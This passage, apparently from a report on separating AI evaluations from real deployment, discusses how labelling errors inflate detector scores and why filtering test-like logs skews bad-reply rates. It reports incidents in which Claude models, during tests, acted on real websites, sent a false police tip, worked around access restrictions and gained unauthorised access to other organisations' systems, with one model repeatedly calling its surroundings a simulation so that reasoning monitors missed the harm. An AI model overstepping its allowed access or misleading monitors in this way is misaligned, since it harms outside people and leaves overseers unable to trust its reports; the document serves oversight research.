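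Labelling errors can even raise a detector's measured AUROC. People or models who assign provenance labels by appearance will tend to mislabel the same transcripts that the detector misclassifies. For example, if a realistic test is labelled "deployment" and the detector gives it a low score for being a test, the researcher counts this as a success. In the extreme case, where the labels are the detector's own classifications, its AUROC is 1 regardless of whether those classifications are correct.

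Because of patterns like these, a provider shouldn't simply delete conversations that look like tests. In the log of 100,000, deleting every flagged conversation would remove 990 of the 1,000 evaluations, but also 5,326 real conversations, disproportionately homework, carefully formatted requests and automated jobs. Suppose the model gives 100 bad replies per 100,000 in conversations of that kind and 20 per 100,000 in the rest. The true rate would be about 24, but the rate in the filtered log would be 20, because the provider would have removed some of the conversations in which its model does worst.

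It is safer to exclude only test accounts and requests that the provider's own evaluation software has marked. For the rest, the provider can take separate random samples of the flagged and unflagged conversations, identify the senders where possible, and estimate how many tests each group contains. That gives an estimate of e while keeping the homework in the log. Some senders will remain unknown, and the provider should report them as unknown.

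### Evaluations that reached real websites

A correct "evaluation" label doesn't guarantee that a run was harmless, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed. Anthropic reported further cases in 2026.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes cases in which Claude acted on real websites, some run by US government agencies. Among other things, Claude submitted a sensitive form when it shouldn't have and worked around restrictions on data access. The company says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) covers one case. Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, and it sent a false tip about an unsolved killing through a police website. The site marked the tip as spam, so it never reached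 investigators. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them almost three months later.

That run's purpose was evaluation, because nobody wanted the tip. But it left a false record in somebody else's data. If the website had used an AI model to sort its tips, that model's provider would have logged the request as ordinary deployment.

In September, Anthropic analysed four more serious incidents, all from cybersecurity tests, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The prompts labelled the model as having no internet access, but this was false because a mistake in the set-up had left the connection open. One model, Claude Mythos 5, kept describing its surroundings as a simulation despite clear evidence that they were real. When researchers reran parts of the transcript with stronger hints that the internet was real, the model still took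 harmful actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

The internet connection was sometimes deliberate. The UK's AI Security Institute turned on internet access for its tests, which was its standard practice at the time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope and affected real people and organisations.

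Anthropic's tests showed that monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact would have missed the Mythos 5 incident from its September analysis, because they treated the model's repeated statements about a simulation as true. Developers would do better to take the record of network access from the computers that ran the test and store it separately from both the prompt and the provenance label.

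Without such a record, checking old transcripts is a huge job. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts that it believed might have involved internet access, but missed a set that did involve it. Its second search covered roughly 481 million. Software looked for signs of a connection, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review. The review found the four known incidents again, which spanned seven runs, and no others as severe. Incidents are so rare that even an excellent detector needs a second stage to filter out false alarms.

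*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations after the October cases. This should make the label "evaluation" a more reliable sign that nobody outside can get hurt. It also means testing web agents on copies of websites, which a model may recognise as copies.
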